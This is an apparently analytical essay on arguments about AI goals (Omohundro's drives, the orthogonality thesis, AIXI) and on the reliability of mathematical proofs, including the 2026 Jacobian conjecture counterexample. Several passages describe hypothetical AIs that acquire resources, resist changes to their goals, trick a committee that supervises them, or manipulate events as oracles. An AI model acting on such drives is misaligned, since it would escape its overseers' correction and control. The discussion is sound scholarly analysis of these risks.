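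None of this affects Searle's main argument, whose first premise is that a program can converse fluently in Chinese. Today's language models confirm that such a program is possible, but they don't settle what follows from it. Defenders can also point out that experts still disagree about what these systems are doing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of whether AI can reason as far from settled. But because Searle's argument holds however well a machine performs, nobody can use it to predict what a machine will do. For the same reason, it is no objection to the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, which requires a machine to plan well but not to understand anything in Searle's sense.

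### Omohundro's AI drives

The last of the five cases is an argument on the other side, that AI is dangerous. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain "drives", even if nobody programmed them in. In one of his examples, a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess improves itself, protects itself and acquires resources, because each helps it win. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is closely related.

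Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AI systems could end up with such drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because Omohundro shows how each step would serve the original goal. They find several hidden assumptions in the strong claim.

One argument against Omohundro's AI drives comes from comparing AI systems with people. Many people avoid improving their reasoning or turn down powerful careers. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, as Bostrom and Armstrong argued in defending orthogonality, then an AI could be equally unambitious. Omohundro therefore has to assume either that typical superintelligent machines would want different things from many people, or that those people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The comparison isn't decisive, because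 people learn slowly and live short lives, so a person who turns down power may be making a sensible trade-off that a fast, long-lived machine would not face.

Omohundro also assumes that AI systems will turn themselves into maximisers of expected utility, agents that give every outcome a numerical value and choose whatever has the highest value on average. He infers from a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern that any other kind of agent can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to the drink they prefer. A trader could keep selling them swaps until their money ran out. But people have inconsistent preferences and rarely lose money this way repeatedly, so the pressure to change may be weak. An agent might also judge the change too dangerous, because a strict maximiser sacrifices anything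 its values leave out.

The strong claim also requires the drives to be powerful enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible for an AI with a simple goal, but unproven. They conclude that Omohundro's work is much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They also think it could serve as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, which designers can use to explain how their own system would differ.

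They also give such warnings more weight because the people who made them found a flaw in every easy solution critics proposed, although those people were judging attacks on their own views.

Their distinction between "could" and "would" has held up well since 2014. Chess programs now play far better than any human, yet they do not try to acquire resources. They don't refute Omohundro's argument, because they consider only moves on a board, whereas the machine he describes can make plans about the world and itself. But they show that the strong claim must also require the ability to make such plans, since a machine can be superhuman at pursuing a goal without it.

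## The Jacobian conjecture and the error rate of mathematics

Mathematical conjectures are sometimes settled definitively, which rarely happens with philosophical arguments about machines. In July 2026, a short social media post refuted the Jacobian conjecture in every dimension above two. Mathematicians had been publishing proofs of it since 1884, all of them flawed.

### From nearby points to all points

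A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) sends the point (3, 1) to (3, 10). The polynomial map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it.

The Jacobian matrix of a map is a table showing how fast each output changes with each input. Its determinant, a number calculated from the table, measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around a point. In the example, the determinant is (1 × 1) − (0 × 2x) = 1 at every point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, because it sends neighbouring points to different places.

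The conjecture is that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Mathematicians usually state it for complex numbers. The one-variable case is easy to prove, since a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

A map can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole. On the spiral ramp of a multi-storey car park, two cars close together always have different positions on the ground plan, but cars on different floors can have the same position. The Jacobian conjecture is that this kind of overlap never happens for polynomial maps whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

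### More than a century of flawed proofs

Most histories credit the conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller, who stated it in 1939. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, found that Ludwig Kraus had published the two-variable version in 1884 as a theorem, with a proof.

Kraus studied how the points that the map sends to a given target change as the target moves. Their number can drop only if two of them merge or some run off to infinity. A nonzero determinant rules out merging. Kraus thought that essentially the same calculation ruled out escape to infinity, but in that case the calculation used a derivative that does not exist. Rodríguez Díaz notes that controlling what happens at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches to the problem.

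The well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner also claimed proofs of the conjecture. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, other mathematicians found subtle errors in both. A letter quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a survey by the essayist Gwern, says that Segre published three wrong proofs, that Claude Chevalley accepted a wrong proof when he reviewed it, and that Igor Shafarevich used the conjecture as an established fact. As recently as 2017, Han's *A proof of the Jacobian conjecture* claimed to prove it in every dimension.

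Some correct results also made the conjecture look more promising than it was. In 1980 Stuart Wang proved it for polynomials of degree two or less, in any number of variables. Van den Essen's *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* gives a proof in a few lines. Suppose the map sends two different points to the same place. Along the line between them, each output is a quadratic (or simpler) function with equal values at both ends, so its slope is zero at the midpoint. Since every output has zero slope there, the determinant must also be zero there, which contradicts the assumption that it is never zero.

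The argument fails for cubics, because the slopes of different outputs can reach zero at different places. But Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that a proof for degree three, in all dimensions, would settle the entire conjecture. A mathematician in 1982 could therefore say that degree two was proved and only degree three remained.

### Alpöge's map

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its three outputs are

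f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term is zero except the z in f₁, which gives −1/4. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

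f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The last point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the previous one only in the signs of x and y. Changing those signs leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the sign of every term in f₂ and f₃, so both are still zero. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

The determinant takes longer to check. Very close to (0, 0, 0), the map is roughly (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2. Surprisingly, the map's determinant is −2 everywhere else too. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why this looks like a miracle in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For polynomials of degree seven in three variables, the determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients would have to be zero for it to be constant. Each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust.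 (The post gives 1,299 instead of 1,329, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect his point.) Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

The map also refutes the conjecture in four or more dimensions, since one can add variables and leave them unchanged. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the proof checker Lean had confirmed the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in another system, Isabelle. They also proved that the entries in their formal matrix are the derivatives of the map, because a proof checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement.

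Some mathematicians were less impressed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes Andrew Blumberg, who thought the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". They wanted an explanation, which a counterexample does not have to provide.

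### The gap at infinity

An explanation arrived within days. Tao's version starts from the fact that a cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. If we change one of these pairs slightly, the roots of the cubic also move only slightly, so we can still tell which root came from the linear factor, as long as the quadratic did not share it. Once we fix how the two factors are scaled, multiplication is reversible near every pair with no shared root, but not overall.

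These pairs do not form an ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao had to find a slice of them that does. He found one and showed that it gives essentially Alpöge's map, but he admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why that slice works.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes the same map in terms of tangent lines to a curve. The map sends three points to a typical target. Where two of these points would otherwise merge, they run off to infinity instead. For example, the only point that the map sends to (−16/27, 0, 1) is (1/2, −8/3, 16). If we increase the target's first coordinate by 0.0001, two more points appear, with x close to 50 and −50. If we increase it by only 0.000001, their x values are near 500 and −500. Gao calls this "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded". Kraus thought he had ruled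 it out for two variables in 1884.

The map can be found with elementary mathematics. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derives essentially the same map from the question of whether x + x²y + x³z could be one of the three outputs. Its author had assumed that the simpler polynomial x + x²y was unlikely to work, but noticed after finding the map that replacing y with y − xz gives a counterexample with exactly that output.

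### Two dimensions and what specialists expected

The two-dimensional conjecture is still open. Gao points out that the new counterexamples do not affect it, and *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) still listed it as unsolved in October. T. T. Moh verified it for polynomials up to degree 100, which rules out any simple counterexample but leaves infinitely many degrees unchecked.

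Kraus's and Han's proofs were both wrong. Kraus's theorem may still be true, but Han's conclusion is false because it covered every dimension.

Many experts did not believe the full conjecture, despite all these attempted proofs. Harvard Mathematics Department's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book saying that the two-dimensional version was "widely believed" but that people suspected the conjecture was false in higher dimensions. Edward Formanek wrote in 2011 that there was strong evidence for the two-variable conjecture but not for the general one. Peter Woit said in 2004 that many people thought it was false for more than two variables.

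The specialists' doubts were reasonable. They knew of near-counterexamples, such as Sergey Pinchuk's map over the real numbers, whose determinant is never zero but isn't constant. The people who published false proofs were a poor guide to what the field believed, since someone who doubts a conjecture is unlikely to spend years trying to prove it.

### Other conjectures settled in 2026

AI systems settled several other famous conjectures in 2026, so we can compare what researchers had expected with the results. The expectations in the table are rough, since in most cases the evidence for them is that researchers proposed the statement as a conjecture and built other work on it.

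| Conjecture | What it claims | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n | True | False |
| Jacobian, three or more dimensions | A constant nonzero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse | Doubtful | False |
| 3SUM | Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps | True | False |
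| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | True | False |
| Polynomial Hirsch | A short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | Unclear | False |
| VP ≠ VNP | No efficient algebraic method computes a quantity called the permanent | True | True |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | On most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data | True | True |
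| Local smoothing | There is a particular limit on how sharply waves can focus | True | True |
| Riemann hypothesis | Certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line | True | True |

Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

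Computer scientists worked on the assumption that the exponent in the running time could not go below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for all-pairs shortest paths. When researchers could not prove that another problem was hard, they would show instead that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for one of these two. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, though the gains are far too small to matter in practice.

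Opinion on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is harder to judge. The conjecture was already a fallback, because the original Hirsch conjecture, which set a much tighter limit on the path, was disproved in 2010. In November 2026, Gil Kalai announced in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that the weaker version was false too.

The four conjectures that AI systems proved were ones researchers had expected to be true. Scott Aaronson reported the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which he had proposed with Andris Ambainis. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing, a conjecture from 1991, and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), written four months before the Riemann proof, describes the hypothesis as something most people believed.

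Excluding Hirsch, the expected answer was right in five cases and wrong in three. But one paper refuted both the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures, so they hardly count as separate failures. VP ≠ VNP is also a claim that no efficient method exists, and it held, so the kind of claim did not determine the outcome.

These nine conjectures became news because AI systems succeeded with them, so they are not a random sample. We have no matching list of the famous conjectures that AI systems tried and failed to settle. Success also depends on the type of problem. According to Quanta Magazine, AI's greatest mathematical successes had been with Erdős's problems, and mathematicians were trying to work out what makes those problems unusual. Monash Lens suggests that the difficulty with the Jacobian conjecture was searching an enormous space for an object that was easy to check once found.

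If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, such a list can make experts look wrong much more often than they are. Suppose experts believe 100 open conjectures and are right about 90 of them. If AI systems prove a tenth of the true ones and refute half of the false ones, they settle 14 conjectures, five of which are false. Someone who looked only at the settled cases would conclude that experts are wrong 36% of the time, when the real figure is 10%.

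Long-open problems are also biased towards false conjectures, because mathematicians have already proved many of the true ones that were easy to prove, whereas no attempt to prove a false one can succeed. If most mathematicians working on a conjecture try to prove it, nobody may look hard for a counterexample. Gwern's survey recounts that Erik Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove a conjecture about knots, then one day tried to disprove it and succeeded within hours.

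### How often accepted proofs are wrong

A refuted conjecture does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake in a proof. Nobody had proved the 3SUM conjecture, and its supporters relied on decades of failure to find a faster method. To estimate how reliable proofs are, we need to know how often accepted proofs turn out to have errors.

Estimates of the error rate vary widely. Gwern's survey reports one mathematician's guess of about one error in 333, and another's view that fewer than 1% of papers were seriously flawed. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most new results in the papers under review were true, but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". These are all impressions, and Gwern acknowledges that discussion of the subject, including the survey, is almost entirely anecdotal.

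In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) tried to measure the error rate directly by having an AI system referee tens of thousands of arXiv preprints. The paper's figures changed considerably between two versions released in the same month.

| Field | Early November | 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 9.6% of 23,761 papers | 9.6% of 23,761 papers |
| Geometric topology | 6.5% of 13,209 papers | 3.6% of 446 papers |
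| Category theory | 0% of 93 papers | 6.1% of 3,720 papers |
| Dynamical systems | Not given | 11.4% of 20,666 papers |

The later version still mentions a 0% rate for category theory in places and offers reasons why it should be so low. It also labels its geometric topology sample as partial without explaining what happened to the other 12,763 papers.

Rivin's percentages are rates of flagged errors, not confirmed ones, and the paper does not report how many flags human experts confirmed. It lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the verdict on four of them is "both wrong", meaning the AI system judged its own attempt wrong too. The flag on Dirichlet's theorem about prime numbers concerns the argument in one paper, and Rivin accepts that the theorem is true.

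The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In the study of AI papers by Bianchi and colleagues, the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, but a potentially substantive one in only about a quarter to a third. Someone could cite either number as the field's error rate. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) offers smaller-scale but more reliable evidence. It examines individual errors by prominent mathematicians, other researchers and the author himself, and considers how software could have caught some of them earlier.

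A 1% to 10% chance of a real flaw seems a reasonable estimate for a published proof that nobody has checked by computer. That is much higher than the rate at which journals retract papers.

### Flawed proofs of true theorems

A theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed. In Gwern's survey, wrong proofs of true theorems seem much more common than wrong proofs of false ones. When David Hilbert's publishers planned a collected edition of his papers, they found many errors, some serious. They hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. According to an account quoted in the survey, she could repair every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

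Isaac Newton once gave two arguments for the same answer to a problem in probability. One was right and the other was completely wrong, but readers took more than 250 years to notice the error because the answer was correct. Early calculus is a larger example of correct results reached by faulty arguments. It relied on "infinitesimals", which mathematicians sometimes treated as zero and sometimes as very small numbers. Later mathematicians rebuilt the subject on sound definitions and recovered its main results.

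False theorems have also lasted a long time. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published what looked like a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, which asks whether differential equations of a certain kind always exist. He still believed it was correct when he died in 1967. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989, after mathematicians had accepted the false answer for about eighty years.

Most of the flawed proofs in these stories had true conclusions, and the real share may be even higher, because errors in proofs of true theorems are probably harder to notice. A single counterexample can expose a false theorem, but a gap in the proof of a true one comes to light only if someone reads the proof closely.

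If 5% of published proofs have a serious flaw and nine in ten of those still have true conclusions, then only one theorem in 200 is false. Both figures are guesses, but they show how theorems can be more reliable than their proofs. In the formula for flawed arguments, P(X | not A), the probability that a conclusion is true when the argument for it is flawed, is high. A mathematician who finds a flaw in a proof should usually expect to be able to fix it.

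The Jacobian conjecture shows why we can't always assume that a result is probably true even if its proof is flawed. In two dimensions, finding a flaw in a proof gave little reason to think the conjecture was false. In higher dimensions, many specialists already doubted the conjecture, so P(X | not A) should have been much lower for a proof like Han's.

Gwern attributes the general pattern to mathematicians' feel for which statements are true, which often guides them to the right theorem before they have a sound proof. They develop this feel by working on many problems and finding out when they were wrong. Anders Sandberg, who helped devise the formula for flawed arguments, notes that philosophers also seem to have a good sense of what works in their field, but he suspects that such a sense doesn't carry over to other fields. He sees no comparable "nose for truth" in risk assessment, which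 draws on many fields at once.

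## The arguments for orthogonality, tested

Nobody can yet check intuitions about the goals of superintelligent machines the way mathematicians can check theirs, against later proofs and counterexamples. Confidence in orthogonality therefore depends on how good the arguments for it are. The main arguments support stronger or weaker versions of the thesis, and some support less than their defenders suggest.

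### Many minds, and facts without values

The oldest argument is that there are so many possible minds that at least one will surely pursue paperclips. Arbital admits that this reasoning could apply to any property of a mind. To a sceptic, it supports at best an "ultraweak" thesis, on which paperclip-loving minds are possible but may all be feeble or defective. Even weak orthogonality requires more than this, because at least one such mind must be highly intelligent.

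A better argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. "It is sunny" does not imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add something like "it is better to get some sun". Orthogonality needs only the weaker point that someone can work out the facts without deciding what ought to be done. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?" are both factual questions. A machine can answer them and carry out the plan that would produce the most paperclips without making any moral judgement, mistaken or otherwise.

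But a real machine has limited time and must choose which questions to think about and which experiments to run. That choice looks like a value judgement, and Arbital concedes that Hume's distinction alone does not cover it. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that Hume's point seems strong for the final goal but weak for the process of pursuing it. The argument therefore supports weak orthogonality, at least for a machine with unlimited time to think, but does not settle the question of efficiency.

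### Useful means and stable goals

The argument from shared means is meant to fill this gap. A paperclip maximiser can do science, save money and be polite for the sake of paperclips. A critic might say that it would lack curiosity and so never discover electromagnetism. But if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, the critic has described a better plan for making them, and an agent at least as clever as the critic would have thought of it.

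If that is right, the odd goal barely hinders the agent, which is close to strong orthogonality. The unstated assumption is that the agent can easily tell which research will prove useful. A curious scientist doesn't have to work that out, and much useful research began with no visible application.

The same convergence on means is better known as a reason to fear AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines it with orthogonality and concludes only that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we should not be *extremely* confident before releasing an agent that it won't do so.

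Another argument is that an agent has reason to keep the goals it already has. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes the same reasoning in a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its current goal.

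Häggström also gives an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine accepts because doing so leads to more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström therefore ask whether a goal and a level of intelligence have to be compatible in every environment or only in some. Cases like this are a problem only for the version of the thesis that requires compatibility in every environment.

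The argument from stable goals shows that an intelligent agent would usually *try* to keep its goal, but it assumes that a highly intelligent agent could have that goal.

### AIXI and other constructions

Defenders of weak orthogonality can also describe an agent that would work with any goal. The usual example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts in steps, and after each step it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a weight. An environment ν whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^−K, so simple environments count for more. If V(π, ν) is the reward that a rule of behaviour π can expect in environment ν, with later rewards discounted, then the rule's overall score is

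score(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

where w(ν) is the weight and the sum runs over all the environments. AIXI follows the rule with the highest score.

AIXI's formula does not depend on what the reward is for. Someone could tie the reward to paperclips or to lives saved without changing the rest of the agent. Orthogonality is therefore built into this class of agents, and if AIXI counts as a mind, no goal is common to all minds.

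But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and it pursues a reward signal, not the thing the signal is meant to measure. Arbital grants that it would be hard to redesign AIXI so that its goal was to make huge diamonds. So AIXI supports orthogonality better for goals about the agent's own inputs than for goals about the outside world.

Armstrong calls AIXI the best theoretical agent there is, more successful than any other up to a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that this depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and nobody knows how to choose one. A program's weight depends on its length, so changing the language changes the weights. This adds at most a fixed number of errors for a system that only predicts, but it can ruin the performance of a system that acts.

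One of their examples is a set of weights that makes AIXI dogmatic. For any rule that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", some weights make AIXI 99% sure that breaking the rule even once means zero reward forever. The expected reward from breaking it is then less than 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. Because it never breaks the rule, it never finds out that its belief is false. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine every existing proof that AIXI is optimal. Under the wrong weights, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard mathematical measure of intelligence, while a simple fixed rule scores close to the maximum.

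Hutter had already explained in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as one that knew its environment from the start. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration can ease the problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were in that environment.

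This damages the argument for orthogonality less than AIXI itself. The bad weights don't favour kindness over making paperclips, and an existence claim needs only one good set of weights. But Armstrong's description of AIXI relied on a hidden assumption about the weights, and specialists took years to find out how much depended on it.

AIXI also cannot rewrite itself, so it doesn't show that a goal would survive self-improvement. To argue that one would, Arbital cites research on "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals. As of early 2017, the computing time of the most advanced designs grew roughly as a double exponential. If a problem of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, the number of steps for size 10 has 309 digits. Arbital argues that a critic would have to claim that people can make such designs efficient for kind goals but not for paperclips. That claim would be strange,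 but strong orthogonality could fail in less strange ways, such as a modest extra difficulty for some goals.

### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong tries to extend the AIXI argument to machines that could physically exist. He imagines a vastly intelligent, AIXI-like being with goal G that has to design a real-world AI with the same goal. It would design the most effective one possible. This being could never exist, but that doesn't matter because Armstrong is only asking whether the AI it designs could.

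If no efficient real-world agent can have goal G, even the designer's best design will be inefficient. The thought experiment therefore works only if an efficient design exists, which is what Armstrong wants to show.

He also lists seven things that someone who denies the thesis has to accept. Among them are that, for some goal G, no training by reward and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursues G, and that even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve it. He finds these extraordinarily hard to believe. But he says that most of them follow from the first item, that no efficient real-world algorithm has goal G, so they show what that claim implies without adding independent evidence against it.

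Armstrong's most persuasive example is the human society, since people will do almost anything for pay or under threat. But a person who makes paperclips at gunpoint still has a different final goal, to stay alive. Armstrong answers by putting the gunman and the worker into one program. The gunman can be a simple routine that checks progress towards the goal G and punishes the rest of the program when there is none. The combined program then pursues G. This is a good argument about human-level AI, where the worker cannot easily outwit the gunman. Armstrong concedes that a similar scheme, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

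Armstrong's argument from oracles doesn't rely on threats. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If one were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, that AI could ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think oracles are impossible. This is his best argument for weak orthogonality in the physical world. It rests on the unstated assumption that a system can be good at prediction without having goals of its own that interfere. Jessica Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* mentions a familiar worry that an oracle might manipulate events to make its predictions come true.

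### Whether the arguments prove too much

An argument proves too much if it would also establish something false. Arbital tests the case for orthogonality by checking whether it would also show that powerful minds can believe that 2 + 2 = 5. In the comments, Geraschenko (2016) asked whether it would also show that they can have circular preferences, like those of someone who keeps paying to swap between tea, coffee and juice.

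| Argument | Would it support powerful minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5? | Would it support powerful minds with circular preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | Yes | Yes |
| Is and ought | In its crude form | In its crude form |
| Shared means | No, because wrong sums spoil plans | No, because other agents can exploit them |
| Stable goals | Hardly, because evidence corrects beliefs | Disputed |
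| Constructions | No | No, because numerical scores cannot go round in a circle |

In the crude form of Hume's argument, something in a mind causes it to prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, so a mind with different causes could prefer the reverse. But the same reasoning applies to a mind's arithmetic, which could also differ if its causes did. In the better form, preferences are not part of the physical world the agent has to predict, so changing them doesn't affect its predictions, whereas changing its arithmetic would make them worse.

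The argument from stable goals also has a parallel about beliefs, which fails. An agent that thinks the sky is green expects any future self that thinks it's blue to be wrong, so by the same reasoning it would seem to have a reason to protect its belief. But it knows that a camera could settle the question, and it wants its future self to believe what the camera shows. A wish for paperclips doesn't depend on what a camera shows.

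Geraschenko compared the argument from size to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". But a theorem shows that every integer above 1 has only one (for 60, it is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), however many integers there are. He thought there might also be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

Yudkowsky replied that the early arguments were only meant to stop people from asking what "AI" will want, as if AI were one species. He said that once the arguments turn to stable goals and tiling agents, they no longer support agents with circular preferences. He added that nothing he wanted to infer from orthogonality required such agents.

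Geraschenko objected that an agent with circular preferences might protect them and, because it did, never become powerful. He is right that the argument from stable goals therefore does not show that an agent can keep its goal and also become arbitrarily intelligent. But nobody has found a defect in paperclip-making like the one in circular preferences.

He also complained that the meaning of "goal" can shift. If it covers only goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition. If it covers everything that current theory has not excluded, the thesis is probably false. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) raises a related problem with Bostrom's wording. In 2012 Bostrom allowed for "some weak constraints" on which goals go with which levels of intelligence. In his 2014 book he no longer called the constraints weak, but still said they must not obscure the basic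 point. The essay argues that, strictly speaking, the constraints defeat that point.

Arbital rules out the easiest way of making the thesis true by definition. On its account, it would count against the thesis if it were especially hard to keep pursuing paperclips, or to build a successor that did. So the thesis could be false, and Christiano thought it might be.

### The 99% votes

Arbital readers could vote on how likely they thought the orthogonality thesis was, and Christiano (2015) was surprised by how confident they were. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" included a dumb search with enormous computing power, or whether the agent had to be efficient. If it had to be efficient, he wrote, "99% seems clearly crazy". He also found it odd that the Arbital article gave no plausible way for the thesis to be false.

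Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had been thinking of a stricter standard, in which efficiency approaches 100% as the system becomes more sophisticated. Even for a version that required only 50% efficiency, he thought 99% confidence was much too high, though he "would at least go for 'very likely'". He also pointed out that the claim has to hold for any goal, not just paperclips, and thought it was much more likely to fail for human values.

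Yudkowsky answered that he had not said 99% lightly, and worried that they were discussing different claims. He asked what kind of failure Christiano had in mind, and Christiano gave three examples.

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which come to favour their own spread over the agent's goal. Holding them back takes constant effort. A system that simply wants to expand its influence might save some of that effort, which would give it an advantage.
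- Some useful algorithms may work by optimising sensory signals, as AIXI does. Redirecting them towards the outside world might use up a constant share of the agent's resources.
- There may be no such thing as a large general-purpose engine that works for whatever goal someone plugs in. If an agent's behaviour has to reflect its goal at every level above a certain size, complicated goals will cost more than simple ones.

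He thought a more general point mattered more than any of these: "we really don't know what's going on here." The only argument for orthogonality he considered robust was that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal. That argument doesn't cover efficiency, and he found even that "a bit dicey", so he would not go as high as 99% confidence in the version of orthogonality that ignores efficiency.

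Christiano noted that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, perhaps very bad. If efficient AI can pursue only some goals, human welfare may not be one of them.

To estimate the damage, he imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. If productivity varied at random by about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. He called that regrettable but far from catastrophic. A project at 50% efficiency would win about 24% of the time, and one at 10% would win about 1%. He worried that people might argue sloppily that a safer approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the real figure is 0.0001%.

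He also said that the disagreement was not especially important and that he mostly found the 99% votes amusing. But he rejected 99% for every version they discussed, so the disagreement was not just a misunderstanding about definitions. Yudkowsky gave no argument in the exchange for 95% efficiency rather than 50%. AIXI does not provide one, since it ignores how much computation is needed.

### The cost of keeping a goal

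Later critics tried to explain where a loss of efficiency might come from. Taylor argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. People normally define a goal using some picture of what exists, and a more intelligent agent will revise that picture. Paperclips are a natural category for creatures about as clever as humans. A mind that described the world using fundamental physics would have to translate "paperclip" into those terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing so.

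*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that the constant translation would handicap it against rivals that simply pursue more intelligence and power. *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that neither humans nor powerful neural networks fully separate their goals from the rest of their thinking.

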